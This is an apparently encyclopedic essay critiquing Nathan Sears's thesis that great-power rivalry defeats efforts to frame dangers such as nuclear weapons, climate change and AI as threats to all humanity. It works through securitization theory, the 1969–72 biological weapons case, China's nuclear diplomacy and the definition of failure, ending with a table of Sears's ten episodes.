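# Critiques of the thesis that great-power rivalry defeats attempts to treat threats as threats to all humanity

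## The argument that rivalry defeats humanity-level security framing

The rivalry thesis is a claim about why governments do too little about dangers that could kill or ruin everyone. According to the thesis, rival great powers put national security ahead of humanity's survival, so credible warnings about nuclear weapons, climate change or advanced artificial intelligence (AI) fail to bring an adequate response. The Canadian political scientist Nathan Sears developed the argument in his University of Toronto doctoral dissertation, *Great Power Rivalry and Macrosecuritization Failure*. He defended it in October 2022 (Lecavalier and Stiles 2023), though later writers often date it to 2023. Sears died in March 2023, before he could turn the dissertation into a book or answer most of his critics, so the replies have to come from other scholars or from the work he left.

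Sears used the term "macrosecuritization failure"; "rivalry thesis" is a convenient label for his argument. To understand his term, readers first need to understand securitization, an idea he borrowed from security studies and put to a new use.

### How an issue becomes a matter of security

Securitization is the process by which an audience comes to accept an issue as a threat to survival that justifies extraordinary measures. Suppose a routine test finds bacteria in a town's water. The town can refer the result to its works department, which weighs replacing the old pipes against road repairs in next year's budget. Or the mayor can announce on the radio that the water may kill residents, shut off the supply and hire a contractor that night without the competitive bidding the law normally requires. The bacteria count is the same in both cases, but the issue is securitized only if the mayor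 presents it as a threat to survival and the town accepts that claim as grounds for the emergency measures.

Each part of this story has a name in the theory. The mayor is the securitizing actor, a person or body with enough authority to present an issue as a threat to survival. The townspeople are the referent object, the thing said to need protection. The audience is whoever has to agree, in this case the residents who must live with dry taps and the councillors who must waive the bidding rules. Shutting off the water and skipping the bids are the extraordinary measures, which nobody would normally tolerate. If the residents and councillors do not agree, the mayor has attempted a securitization and failed.

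Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde gave securitisation theory its standard form in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*, and the approach became known as the Copenhagen School. They started from the speech act, an utterance that does something as well as describing something. E-IR's *Securitisation Theory*, an introduction for students, repeats their examples of placing a bet, making a promise and naming a ship. Calling an issue a matter of security works similarly, because when the claim succeeds, a government may do things it could not do before.

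In *‘Securitization’ revisited*, Balzacq and colleagues contrast this approach with realism, an older school of thought that treats world politics as a contest for power among states with no ruler above them. In the paper's simplified account, realists assume that insecurity comes from objectively threatening facts and that the answer involves force. Securitization scholars look instead for an agreement between a speaker and an audience. They can still accept that some dangers are real, including ones that governments may leave to routine administration for decades. A false danger can also lead to war, and the paper opens with George W. Bush's success in persuading most Americans that Saddam Hussein held usable weapons of mass destruction.

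The theory's least developed part is its account of the audience. Balzacq and colleagues report repeated complaints that there is no settled way to tell when an audience has accepted a claim. A change of policy is one possible sign, but policies change by degrees. There may also be several audiences, each offering a different kind of support. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Tony Blair failed to win the British public's moral support but still got the formal mandate he needed from a vote in Parliament. Balzacq and colleagues suggest looking for the "enabling audience", the one whose agreement empowers someone to act.

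That audience can usually be found for a danger to a town or a state, but it is much harder to find for a danger to all of humanity. This difficulty shaped the next step in the theory.

### Threats to something larger than a state

Most early work on securitization concerned the "middle level" of world politics, where states and similar groups deal with one another. Buzan and Wæver (2009), in *Macrosecuritisation and security constellations*, recalled two reasons to expect most securitization at this level. Such groups can easily cast one another as threats, and a speaker who appeals on behalf of the whole international system has trouble finding an audience. Buzan and Wæver then asked whether the theory had missed something above that level and proposed the concept of macrosecuritization, in which the referent object is larger than a state, such as a civilization or humanity.

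Macrosecuritization follows the same process as before, with an actor, an audience and a claim about survival. Buzan and Wæver considered four candidates: the Cold War, the campaign against nuclear weapons, global climate change and the "global war on terror". Only the anti-nuclear and climate campaigns warned of a physical danger to everyone without naming an enemy people. In the Cold War, each camp claimed to defend a way of life fit for all people and named the other camp as the threat. The war on terror also had a human enemy. So a macrosecuritization can be as divisive as any quarrel between two states, and more so if it draws in allies.

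Sears focused on what he called humanity securitization, which frames a danger as a threat to the survival of all humanity without casting any people as the enemy. He contrasted it with national securitization, which frames the same issue as a matter of the nation's survival, usually against a rival state.

Buzan and Wæver also revived an older idea, the security constellation, which is a set of securitizations linked across different levels. During the Cold War, governments in Asia and elsewhere ranked many regional conflicts below the superpower struggle. In principle, great powers could likewise rank their rivalry below a shared danger while remaining rivals. If that were impossible, there would be little need to explain why it hasn't happened, which is the question Sears asks.

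Claims about threats to all humanity, however, lack the legal and institutional backing that national security claims have. A government that declares a national emergency typically gains legal powers, while an international declaration of a climate emergency mostly acknowledges a serious threat and gives nobody new authority. Anyone making such a claim at the global level therefore has to persuade governments one at a time, especially those that could wreck any arrangement by staying out.

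### Sears's question and his definition of failure

Sears came to the theory from the study of existential risk, which deals with dangers that could end civilisation or the human species. Sears (2020), in *Existential Security*, proposed a framework for security policy centred on humanity's survival. He focused on threats of human origin and warned that treating them as national security matters could make them worse. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, credit him with bringing an explicit theory of security to a field that had mostly left the word unexamined, but they criticise how he used that theory.

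The 2020 article recommended a framework. The dissertation examined why states had not already adopted something like it, that is, why they fail to find the will and the resources to neutralise threats to humankind. In the tribute *Nathan Sears*, Belfield (2023), a Cambridge researcher on existential risk, describes this as a puzzle about why the great powers agreed on extraordinary action over biological weapons and the spread of nuclear weapons, but not over climate change or the international control of atomic energy. General explanations such as human short-sightedness or the absence of a world government do not easily explain this difference, because they apply equally to the agreements and the failures.

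Sears defines macrosecuritization failure as a case in which an actor with a reasonable claim to speak with legitimacy frames an issue as an existential threat to humanity and offers hope of survival through extraordinary action, but the appeal does not bring a response from states "sufficient to reduce or neutralize the danger".

The opening condition excludes dangers that nobody credible has warned about. Governments may be ignoring those too, but through ignorance, which is a different problem from refusal. The closing condition requires results as well as acceptance. In the town example, the mayor might persuade everyone, shut off the supply and bring in tankers, but people could still fall ill because the tankers had been filled from the same reservoir. The Copenhagen School would call this a successful securitization followed by a bad policy, whereas Sears's definition makes it a failure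 because the response did not reduce the danger. His definition would also seem to count as a failure any case in which states all accept that humanity is in danger and then sign a treaty too weak to help.

### Three cases and three variables

The dissertation has three main case studies, set within a wider group of ten episodes. The first is the attempt to put atomic energy under international control, which Sears dated from 1942 to 1946 and which ended without agreement. The second is the effort to ban biological weapons, from 1968 to 1972, which produced the Biological Weapons Convention. The third is AI from 2014 onwards, which was still an open case when he finished. He defended the dissertation a month before ChatGPT was released, so his account predates most of what governments have done about AI.

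His answer was that the great powers collectively decide the fate of a macrosecuritization, and that consensus or rivalry among them is the central dynamic. Whether they reach consensus depends on whether humanity securitization or national securitization prevails as the security narrative. Each narrative includes an account of what needs protecting, what threatens it, and what must be done. In the humanity version of the atomic case, the bomb threatened mankind, and states had to give up some control over the technology. In the national version, the threat was a rival with the bomb, and the remedy was to have more and better bombs.

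Three variables influence which narrative wins.

The first is the stability of the distribution of power in the international system. A shifting balance presumably makes every gain by a rival look like the start of a state's own decline, which strengthens the case for dealing with the rival first. The balance was unstable in 1946, for example, when the United States had the atomic bomb and the Soviet Union was working to build one.

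The second factor is the interests of domestic securitizing actors, the people who present an issue as a security threat, and their power over the state officials who decide how to respond. Many of the physicists who campaigned for international control of nuclear weapons after the war had helped build the bomb, but they began campaigning after the project ended, when they had lost much of their access to those officials. Advocates of a national arsenal were better placed to influence the decision.

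The third variable is what political leaders believe about the threat. Rendall, summarising the 2026 article *Macrosecuritisation Failure and Technological Lock-in*, which builds on Sears, writes that Harry Truman was only half persuaded of the case for international control and that Stalin seems never to have considered it. If that is right, the proposal lacked a convinced backer at the head of either government, whatever the physicists said.

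All three variables favoured the same outcome in 1946, so the case illustrates the theory well but is a poor test of how much each variable matters. According to the dissertation's abstract, macrosecuritization fails when the three together favour national securitization, so that fear of "the Other" outweighs fear of the existential threat. The abstract gives no rule for weighing the variables when they conflict.

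In this account, an unstable balance of power and suspicion of a rival help the national narrative to win. Rivalry then leads the great powers to put national power first, which gives each of them new grounds for suspicion. A loop like this is coherent, and arms races often work that way, but it makes the causal claim harder to establish. Rivalry and national framing nearly always occur together, so an observer cannot easily tell which produced the other. To show that rivalry is the cause, one would want evidence that it preceded the national framing, or a case where intense rivals still chose the humanity framing.

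### The argument as premises

Broken into steps, the rivalry thesis comes to five premises.

1. With no world authority, the great powers decide. No institution has both the standing to speak for humanity and the means to protect it, so the outcome depends on a handful of strong states.
2. Humanity securitization and national securitization compete. Each puts a different referent object first, and a government cannot give top priority to both.
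3. The two framings call for incompatible measures. One leads to mutual restraint, inspection and limits on sovereignty, the other to military strength, deterrence and staying ahead.
4. Rivalry makes the national framing win. When leaders fear the rival more than the shared danger, they act on the fear of the rival.
5. When the national framing wins, the danger is not adequately reduced. States build the dangerous technology, or fail to agree on measures strong enough to contain it.

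In a 2021 paper, Sears approached the first premise in an unusual way, by asking which states have the material capacity to destroy humanity. According to Belfield, he named the United States, Russia and China, and held that this capacity is why they should count as the great powers. On this view, the states that must agree to remove a danger are largely the ones that create it, so a campaign can win over a hundred smaller governments without reducing the danger.

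The debate over AI offers some evidence for the second premise. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, treats talk of existential risk from AI as a securitizing move that can bring political attention, institutional authority and regulatory resources. But AI can be the subject of more than one such move. *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis of twenty-five statements by government agencies, technical and scientific organisations and the media, identifies a tension between national securitization and the portrayal of AI as a global risk to humanity. This is good evidence that both framings are in use, but weaker evidence that they compete in Sears's sense, because a tension between texts does not show that a government that adopts one framing must give up the other.

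The incompatibility claimed in the third premise has to lie in the means of achieving security, because the ultimate interests of the nation and humanity do not conflict. No nation survives the extinction of the species. Sears knew this, and Belfield sums up his lesson as the insight that "existential security is national security". Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity’s failure to establish existential security*, also distinguishes the two kinds of security but calls them often intertwined, because a failure to protect humanity would also defeat the basic aim of national security, which is survival. The means can still conflict. A state that wants to be safe from a rival's bomb builds its own, but making the world safe from bombs requires both states to stop. Where the same measure serves both purposes, the third premise is false for that measure, and the national framing could win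 without making anyone less safe.

The fifth premise needs care for another reason. Sears's definition of macrosecuritization failure includes an inadequate response, so wherever there is failure, the danger remains by definition. Showing that national securitization causes failure therefore requires evidence about the danger itself. Evidence that leaders stopped talking about humanity is not enough, because they might drop that language and still reduce the danger for reasons of cost, prestige or self-interest.

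These five premises explain why attempts to treat threats as threats to all humanity fail, but not what anyone should do about it. Most people who cite Sears want the argument to support a recommendation too, which requires a sixth, unstated premise.

6. Humanity-level framing is the route to safety. If campaigners and governments could get the great powers to accept a danger as a threat to all humanity, the right measures would follow, and other routes are less promising.

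Sears came close to saying this outright in *Existential Security*, where he made humankind the object that policy should protect. But the sixth premise does not follow from the other five. National framing might fail, and humanity framing might fail in a different way, or succeed only through sacrifices that people would not want to make. The best results might also come from treating a danger as ordinary business, with no talk of survival. Most technologies are governed that way, through standards, inspections and liability law.

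### Which premise each objection attacks

The charge of determinism concerns the word "makes" in premise 4, since rivalry could push leaders towards the national framing without determining what they do.

Objections to definitions and case selection apply to premise 5, because a strict standard of success and conveniently chosen cases could make the national framing look more harmful than it is.

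Critics who stress the influence of scientists, campaigners and companies dispute premise 1, arguing that these groups sometimes shape what the great powers want.

Realists reject the importance premise 2 gives to framing because they expect states with no authority above them to compete whatever language their leaders use.

Institutionalists explain cooperation by the costs, rules and incentives that an agreement creates. They doubt premise 4 because the same rivals cooperated far better on protecting the ozone layer than on climate change.

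Premise 4 also faces an objection based on uncertainty, habit and distant harm. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, find that policymakers tend to "eternalize" global threats. Rendall argues that each generation can gain from nuclear deterrence while passing most of the risk to later ones.

Critics who question whether anyone should frame a danger as a threat to humanity dispute premise 6, but they can still accept everything Sears said about rivalry.

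The case for handling catastrophic AI risk through national security contradicts premises 3 and 5, because some steps a state takes to protect itself, such as guarding a dangerous AI model against theft, may also make other states safer.

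## Does rivalry settle the outcome? The charge of determinism

The charge of determinism is that the rivalry thesis leaves governments no real choice. If rivalry makes the national framing win (premise 4), then campaigners and diplomats can do little until the rivalry ends. Whether the charge is fair depends on whether "makes" means that rivalry guarantees this outcome or only that it makes the outcome more likely.

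On a strict reading of the thesis, rival great powers always put the nation first, so every appeal to humanity fails while they remain rivals. On a weaker reading, rivalry makes failure more likely, but some appeals still succeed. On a conditional reading, rivalry defeats an appeal only in certain circumstances, which proponents must specify.

A single case of bitter rivals acting together against a common danger refutes the strict reading, that rivalry always defeats appeals to a shared threat. It is much weaker evidence against the claim that such appeals fail more often when rivalry is strong. To undermine that claim, a critic would have to show that appeals fail about as often when rivalry is weak. The conditional version holds that rivalry defeats appeals under certain circumstances, so a critic can test it by checking whether those circumstances came before the result.

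Sears states his thesis conditionally in his dissertation's abstract: macrosecuritization fails when three variables favour national securitization, and a victory for the humanity narrative "can open space" for agreement among the great powers. His readers sometimes describe his finding as something closer to a tendency. Gideon Futerman's essay *Against Aschenbrenner* (2024), which uses Sears to argue against the idea that the United States must win a race to superintelligent AI, says he shows that failure "tends to occur" once an issue becomes one of national security. The essay also lists four of Sears's ten episodes as at least partial successes: the ozone hole, nuclear winter, the spread of nuclear weapons, and biological weapons.

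That list rules out the strict reading, because all four efforts took shape while the United States and the Soviet Union were adversaries. The weaker reading, that rivalry tends to defeat such efforts, also fits the record poorly. Campaigns on climate change, biodiversity and the abolition of nuclear weapons fell short in the 1990s and 2000s, when great-power rivalry was about as weak as it has been since 1945. Ten episodes that weren't chosen at random can't settle the matter, and the later problems may simply have been harder. Still, if rivalry were the main cause of failure, one would expect the successes to cluster in the years when it was weak.

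These attempts could also fail often even if rivalry didn't determine the outcome. Suppose a measure needs the consent of three great powers, and each has a 70 per cent chance of giving it. If they decide independently, the chance that all three consent is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34 per cent. Real governments watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but a single refusal would still block the measure.

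### What three variables can predict

The conditional reading is the most defensible of the three and the hardest to test. If each of Sears's three variables (the balance of power, domestic actors and leaders' beliefs) can favour either the humanity narrative or the national one, there are eight combinations. The theory makes a clear prediction for the two in which all three variables favour the same narrative. For the other six, the prediction depends on how much each variable counts, and the abstract gives no weights.

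How close the theory comes to determinism depends on how its three variables are weighted. If a single variable on the national side is enough to defeat an appeal, seven of the eight combinations end in failure and the theory is close to deterministic, but if the majority decides, only four do. The failure of atomic control in 1946 fits both rules, because all three variables favoured the national side.

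A further risk is circularity, especially in judging leaders' beliefs. The best evidence of what a president believed is often what the president did. A historian who knows that a leader signed a treaty will look for signs that the leader took the danger seriously, and will probably find some. The leader's belief then seems to explain the signature, but only because the signature helped the historian decide what the leader believed.

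The theory still makes modest predictions. It rules out one outcome, a great-power consensus when all three variables favour the national narrative. It also seems to imply that moving any one variable towards the humanity side should never make failure more likely. A historian could check these predictions against records that governments made before they knew how events would turn out.

### The missing mechanism

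Some of this vagueness comes from securitization theory, which Sears built on. In a forum on the blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientists Goddard and Krebs complain that the theory describes a process without giving a full causal account of it. They ask why speaking of security has such power. It might provoke fear, persuade people through familiar images, or silence opponents who don't want to look weak. Each of these would work and fail in different ways, and the theory doesn't specify which are at work.

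Goddard and Krebs argue that language alone cannot explain which appeals succeed. George W. Bush persuaded Americans to see the attacks of September 2001 as part of a global war on their values, while Franklin Roosevelt, a better speaker, struggled to convince a sceptical public that Germany was an imminent threat. American hawks warned of inevitable conflict with China for some twenty-five years to little effect before the warning began to gain support.

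Sears's variables are a partial answer, since two of them, the distribution of power and the influence of domestic actors, lie outside language. A shifting balance of power could explain why people suddenly listened to an old warning about China. But Sears leaves open how these variables lead to decisions. An unstable balance might frighten leaders, or it might give more influence to officials who wanted a weapon anyway, and each case would call for a different remedy.

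Goddard and Krebs have another objection that bears more directly on determinism. Securitization theory assumes that security overrides other concerns and ends ordinary politics, but states go on arguing about cost even when they agree that a threat is real. They cite Arnold Wolfers, a mid-century realist, who observed that states almost never maximise their security because doing so would mean higher taxes and lost social benefits. So a government can fully accept the national framing and still decline to build a particular weapon. The theory's defenders ought to accept this, since *‘Securitization’ revisited* describes its subject as the politics that make a policy possible, which does not imply that the policy is inevitable.

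The Finnish scholar Heikki Patomäki gives the theory a more modest scope. Duck of Minerva's *Securitization Forum* quotes his description of it as an "ideal-typical model" of a limited social mechanism, a simplified picture of one process among many. On that description, Sears stretched the theory when he used a model of how speakers win over audiences to explain eighty years of great-power behaviour. To do so, he added the distribution of power, a variable from the realist tradition. If that variable explains most of the behaviour, the narratives add little and his theory is a balance-of-power theory with extra vocabulary. If it doesn't, he has to explain why leaders facing much the same balance choose differently.

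Sears can reasonably reply that he included domestic actors and leaders' beliefs to avoid determinism. But this defence works only if those two variables sometimes outweigh the balance of power, and the biological weapons case is a good place to check whether they do.

### Why Nixon gave up germ weapons

In 1969 the United States had a large biological weapons programme and, according to the *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* that year, "no comprehensive or coherent national policy" to guide it. Melvin Laird, the defense secretary, asked for a review in April. The National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified records, notes that he did so in light of the criticism officials expected. Henry Kissinger, President Richard Nixon's national security adviser, agreed, and the study began on 28 May.

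Laird also wanted officials to stop using the term "CBW", for chemical and biological warfare. The summaries in the U.S. State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* record the complaint that the term lumped together two separate programmes. The distinction mattered because officials who treated the programmes separately could give up one and keep the other.

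On 25 November 1969 Nixon renounced biological weapons altogether, even in retaliation, promised to destroy the American stocks and limited biological research to defence. For lethal and incapacitating chemical weapons, he renounced only first use and kept a stockpile for retaliation. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, Kissinger recorded these decisions, ordered a yearly review of the remaining biological research and aligned the United States with a British draft treaty. In February 1970 Nixon extended the renunciation to toxins, which his first announcement had omitted.

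Nixon's advisers argued largely that germ weapons had little military value. Germs take days to act, spread with the weather and may reach the attacker's own troops. A country with nuclear weapons didn't need germ weapons to deter anyone. William Safire, one of Nixon's speechwriters, later recalled the president saying privately that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons.

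The other worry was proliferation. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare*, which discusses the writer Ed Regis's account of the American programme, doubts his suggestion that Nixon renounced biological weapons in reaction to the death of 3,000 sheep near a test site in Utah in 1968, since nerve gas, not a biological agent, had killed them. It finds a different motive more plausible, that defence planners feared poorer hostile states would acquire a cheap "poor man's atomic bomb". Secret American field trials had shown that biological weapons could kill on a massive scale. On this account, the renunciation was meant to mislead other countries into thinking such weapons weren't worth the effort.

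The two reasons are consistent if biological weapons were worth little to a state that already had nuclear arms but a great deal to one that didn't. The United States could then consider the weapons useless to itself and still fear their spread, and a ban would protect its advantage. A ban would also protect everyone else from a pandemic. Nixon publicly stressed this second benefit, speaking of "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences" and of harm to future generations.

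Historians can't be certain how much each reason mattered, though public criticism clearly affected the timing. Nixon was also using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam, and by giving up the weapons his generals valued least, he could satisfy some of his critics while keeping herbicides and tear gas. He may also have disliked the idea of spreading disease, but none of these motives required him to put humanity ahead of the nation.

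### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union at first wanted a single ban on chemical and biological weapons, but it dropped that demand in March 1971. By August the two superpowers had submitted identical drafts. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and came into force on 26 March 1975. *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention* calls it the first multilateral agreement to ban an entire category of weapons of mass destruction. Comoros and Kiribati joined in 2025, bringing the number of member states to 190, according to SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats*.

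The Convention has no inspectors. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union, like the other permanent members, could veto an investigation of itself. The United States had little reason to hold out for a stronger treaty, because it had already decided to disarm and a weak one required no further concessions from it.

The Soviet government signed the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than sixty people. The authorities blamed the deaths on tainted meat. Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992. Belfield's tribute *Nathan Sears* describes the programme as the largest ever and the only one whose capacity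 approached that of nuclear weapons.

Fear of the rival seems to have played a part. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat scientist who left for the United States in 1992, wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's renunciation and assumed that the Americans were hiding their own work. This is the dynamic Sears described, in which suspicion of the other side outweighs fear of the weapon. Without inspections, neither government could easily correct the mistake.

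### Which premises survive the case

Sears seems to have counted biological weapons among the successes. Belfield asks whether a treaty that the Soviets violated on this scale should count. *Against Aschenbrenner* calls the case "(semi-)successful". The answer depends largely on whether success means reaching an agreement or reducing the danger, and the same problem of definition affects Sears's other cases. But the case is evidence about the premises whether or not we call it a success.

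The treaty's history supports premise 1 fairly well. The treaty became possible when the two superpowers agreed on a text, and it failed to contain the danger when one of them cheated. Britain's role weakens this support slightly, because Britain wrote the first draft and was not a great power by Sears's standard.

The American case counts against premise 3, the claim that the two framings call for incompatible measures. Nixon's advisers asked what would serve the United States and concluded that it should destroy its arsenal and back a ban. The humanity framing did not have to defeat the national one. Both were present, the national framing mostly in the memoranda and the humanity framing in the public statement, which is also hard to reconcile with the competition that premise 2 describes.

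The most useful comparison for premise 4 is between the two kinds of weapon Nixon considered. On the same day, after the same review, he abandoned biological weapons but kept chemical ones. Rivalry cannot explain the difference, because he faced the same rival and the same distribution of power in both decisions. The two cases differed in how useful the military expected each weapon to be.

A defender of Sears could fit usefulness under his second variable: few people with influence in Washington would fight for germ weapons, so the national narrative had no strong sponsor. This reply is fair and preserves the conditional reading, but it explains the outcome more by the weapon's usefulness than by rivalry. Before blaming rivalry for any failure, one would then have to ask whether the great powers simply wanted the technology more than they wanted germ weapons.

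The later history of chemical weapons suggests that rivalry still matters for technologies states do want. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which has inspectors, opened for signature only in 1993, after the Cold War ended. Together, the two treaties support the claim that rivalry blocks strong agreements on weapons that great powers expect to need, which is narrower than the claim usually drawn from Sears.

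Great-power rivals sometimes agree to limit weapons that many people in both countries want. Belfield suggests the control of anti-ballistic missiles as another example of great-power consensus. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences by treaty in May 1972, a month after the Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature. Governments also abandon restraint when rivalry is low. The United States withdrew from the missile treaty in 2002, when its relations with Russia were much better than its relations with the Soviet Union had been in 1972. In 2001 it had also rejected a draft protocol that would have added inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. The US government appealed to national security in both decisions, which suggests that treating threats as national can undermine restraint even without a great-power rival.

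The Soviet case is the best evidence for Sears. Distrust of the rival overrode a promise to protect everyone, and the danger grew, consistent with premise 5. But the case doesn't show that rivalry left the Soviet Union no alternative, because the United States faced the same rivalry under the same unverified treaty and destroyed its stocks.

### China's changing position

Another check is to study one country over several decades, because much about the country stays fixed while its rivalries change. In *Chinese Macrosecuritization* (2024), Vuori traces the official language of the People's Republic of China on the Cold War, nuclear weapons, climate change and terrorism throughout each debate. Vuori finds that China has varied in how it adopted and reacted to other actors' appeals on behalf of humanity or some other cause larger than a state.

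China's record on nuclear arms control shows how far a state's position can move. In 1950 China had no bomb, was about to fight the United States in Korea, and backed the Stockholm Appeal, an international petition to ban atomic weapons. By 1963 it was at odds with both superpowers, and it denounced their partial ban on nuclear tests as a way of protecting their monopoly. It tested a bomb the next year, and on the same day promised never to use nuclear weapons first and called for their abolition. It joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1992 and signed the comprehensive test ban in 1996, but has not ratified the latter.

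The moves of the 1990s fit the rivalry thesis, since they came when tension among the great powers was low. The earlier ones fit less well, because China used the language of common survival in 1950 and 1964, when hostility was severe. Both times this language suited China's national interest, first because China had no bomb to give up, and later because the superpowers would have lost far more than China from abolition.

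Vuori writes that when a state claims to speak for humanity, the claim is also "a power-play for a major power position", and that it can fail if other states don't feel compelled to respond. Vuori adds that such appeals can also work against states and undermine their sovereignty, citing the anti-nuclear case. Vuori argues more broadly that contemporary China uses this language for ontological security, a stable sense of who one is. This language lets the government tell a consistent story about China's moral character while the country's place among the major powers shifts.

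If that is right, rivalry doesn't always push humanity's survival off the agenda, and can give a state reasons to talk about it more. Vuori asks whether China, which used to accept other people's global security claims, is starting to make its own, and points to Xi Jinping's "community of a shared future for humankind" and the Global Security Initiative. These proposals have gained prominence as relations with the United States have worsened. China's nuclear arsenal has grown quickly in the same years, so anyone testing Sears on this case has to decide whether to treat China's statements or its arms buildup as the evidence.

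## What counts as failure, and how the cases were chosen

Any verdict on the rivalry thesis depends on which episodes one includes and what one counts as failure, since a government's words and its weapons can support opposite conclusions, as China's do. Sears may have built part of his conclusion into his definitions, and his ten episodes may be too few and too similar to support the rest.

### A conclusion inside a definition

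The problem with the definition came up in the discussion under Gideon Futerman's essay *Against Aschenbrenner*. Futerman had argued that if the national framing leads to macrosecuritization failure, it is "definitionally" dangerous, because Sears's definition of failure includes an inadequate response. One reader objected that nobody can prove a fact about the world from a definition. Futerman admitted he had worded the point poorly and said the real question was whether the national framing's victory causes the failure. He also called the definition "quite slippery" and said he could think of scenarios in which macrosecuritization fails but states still act effectively.

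In Sears's wording, an appeal fails if it does not "catalyze" a sufficient response from states, so a response that has some other cause doesn't count in its favour. Suppose scientists warn that research on a new pathogen could kill everyone, governments ignore them, and every laboratory then drops the research because it is unprofitable. On a strict reading, the episode is still a macrosecuritization failure, even though the danger is gone. The same reading casts doubt on one of the successes. Nixon's advisers argued for giving up germ weapons mainly on military grounds, so it isn't clear how far any appeal on behalf of humanity catalyzed the treaty that followed.

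Sears's explanation has a similar weakness. He found that success depends on consensus among the great powers. But success means that states respond adequately, and the great powers are the states whose response matters most, so a consensus among them to act is already most of a success. This is like explaining a jury's unanimous conviction by saying that all twelve jurors thought the defendant guilty. Explaining why they thought so requires looking at the evidence, the lawyers and the jurors.

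Sears did ask the equivalent questions. His three variables (the balance of power, domestic actors and leaders' beliefs) come before any consensus and could explain it. The circularity therefore weakens his main claim, that consensus or rivalry decides whether these attempts succeed, more than it weakens his explanation of how consensus or rivalry arises.

Sears defines a great power as a state able to destroy humanity, which can make his argument more circular. The memorial page *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)* reprints the abstract of his 2021 paper, which assessed eight leading states against the threats of nuclear war, climate change and AI. If the states that create a danger are great powers by definition, it is not much of a finding that great powers decide whether the danger goes away. The definition also fails to identify the great powers in his first case, because in mid-1946 neither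 the United States, with about nine atomic bombs, nor the Soviet Union, with none, could have destroyed humanity.

### Acceptance, measures and danger

An attempt to present a threat as a threat to all humanity can have three distinct results: the audience accepts the framing, governments take measures, and the danger falls. *‘Securitization’ revisited* distinguishes the collective acceptance of a threat from the policies that acceptance makes possible. Sears's definition adds the effect on the danger. Each result can occur more or less without the others.

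Barack Obama's nuclear policy won acceptance but little else. Ruzicka (2019) points out in *Failed Securitization* that Obama called for the abolition of nuclear weapons and received the Nobel Peace Prize, but also oversaw a massive upgrade of the American arsenal. A 2010 treaty with Russia trimmed deployed warheads but left both countries with more than enough to destroy each other. Climate change followed a similar course for many years. E-International Relations' *A Well-Intentioned Curse?* places the securitization of climate change "between partial success and ultimate failure", because the security framing raised the issue's standing at the United Nations while global climate governance remained ineffective.

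Acceptance can be partial. In the forum post *my new article on how x risky technology gets locked in*, Rendall separates the 1940s disagreement over whether the atomic bomb endangered the future of all humanity from the disagreement over whether it required extraordinary measures. A leader could accept that the bomb posed this danger but still reject extraordinary measures.

Measures can also come without the other two. In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their numbers of long-range missile launchers for five years. Each government defended the deal mainly as good for its own strategic position. The agreement did not limit how many warheads a missile could carry, and both sides' warhead totals kept growing through the decade.

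A danger can also shrink when nobody has accepted the framing or done anything about the danger. Russia's carbon dioxide emissions fell by more than a third in the 1990s because its economy collapsed, not because of climate policy. This is only a partial example, since rising emissions elsewhere outweighed the fall. But a recession, a cheaper substitute or a technical dead end can sometimes have the same effect as a treaty.

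Sears's definition counts all of these as failures, but rivalry would have to play a different part in each. If it stops leaders from accepting the humanity framing, campaigners need better arguments or better access. If leaders accept the framing but fear that a rival will exploit their restraint, the difficulty is in striking a bargain. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and cheated, so the problem there was inspection. States are still working on that problem. Lentzos records in *Biological weapon disarmament and non-proliferation* that a working group on strengthening the treaty met for seventeen days in 2023, half a century after the treaty opened for signature.

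Sears's definition also raises the question of how far the danger must fall. It requires a response sufficient to "reduce or neutralize the danger and ensure the security of humankind", and ensuring humanity's security is a far more demanding standard than reducing a danger. Climate diplomacy has some claim to partial success if reducing the danger is enough, since projections of warming by 2100 are lower now than they were before the Paris Agreement of 2015. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed by the stricter standard, because nine states have nuclear weapons.

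Scholars disagree about how many of these attempts have succeeded. Uchaev and Kvartalnov hold that no attempt to macrosecuritize nuclear weapons or climate change has succeeded. Futerman, listing Sears's cases, puts nuclear winter and the spread of nuclear weapons among the partial successes. Critics therefore can't fairly accuse Sears of setting an impossible standard. They have a better case that he may have applied it unevenly, giving credit for an incomplete treaty on nuclear weapons but not for an incomplete one on climate.

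### Ten episodes

Futerman's essay names all ten of Sears's episodes. Belfield's tribute *Nathan Sears* mentions eight of them and counts the same ones as successes. The dates below for Sears's three main cases (atomic energy, biological weapons and AI) are his own. The global warming dates are those of the climate debate that Uchaev and Kvartalnov studied. The other dates are approximate and run from an early prominent warning to the main treaty or decision.

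| Episode | Dates | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| International control of atomic energy | 1942–1946 | Failure |
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 1958–1968 | Partial success |
| Biological weapons | 1968–1972 | Partial success |
| Ozone layer | 1974–1987 | Partial success |
| Nuclear winter | 1983–1987 | Partial success |
| Global warming | 1987–1992 | Failure |
| Biodiversity loss | 1992 onwards | Failure so far |
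| Prohibition of nuclear weapons | 2007–2017 | Failure |
| Artificial intelligence | 2014 onwards | Unfinished |
| Climate emergency | 2018 onwards | Failure so far |

The ten cases are not independent trials, because four concern nuclear weapons and two concern the climate. Together they cover only six subjects. The statistician Francis Galton raised the general problem in 1888, when an anthropologist presented a count of marriage customs across some 350 societies. Galton pointed out that if neighbouring societies had copied one another, the count might include a single invention many times.

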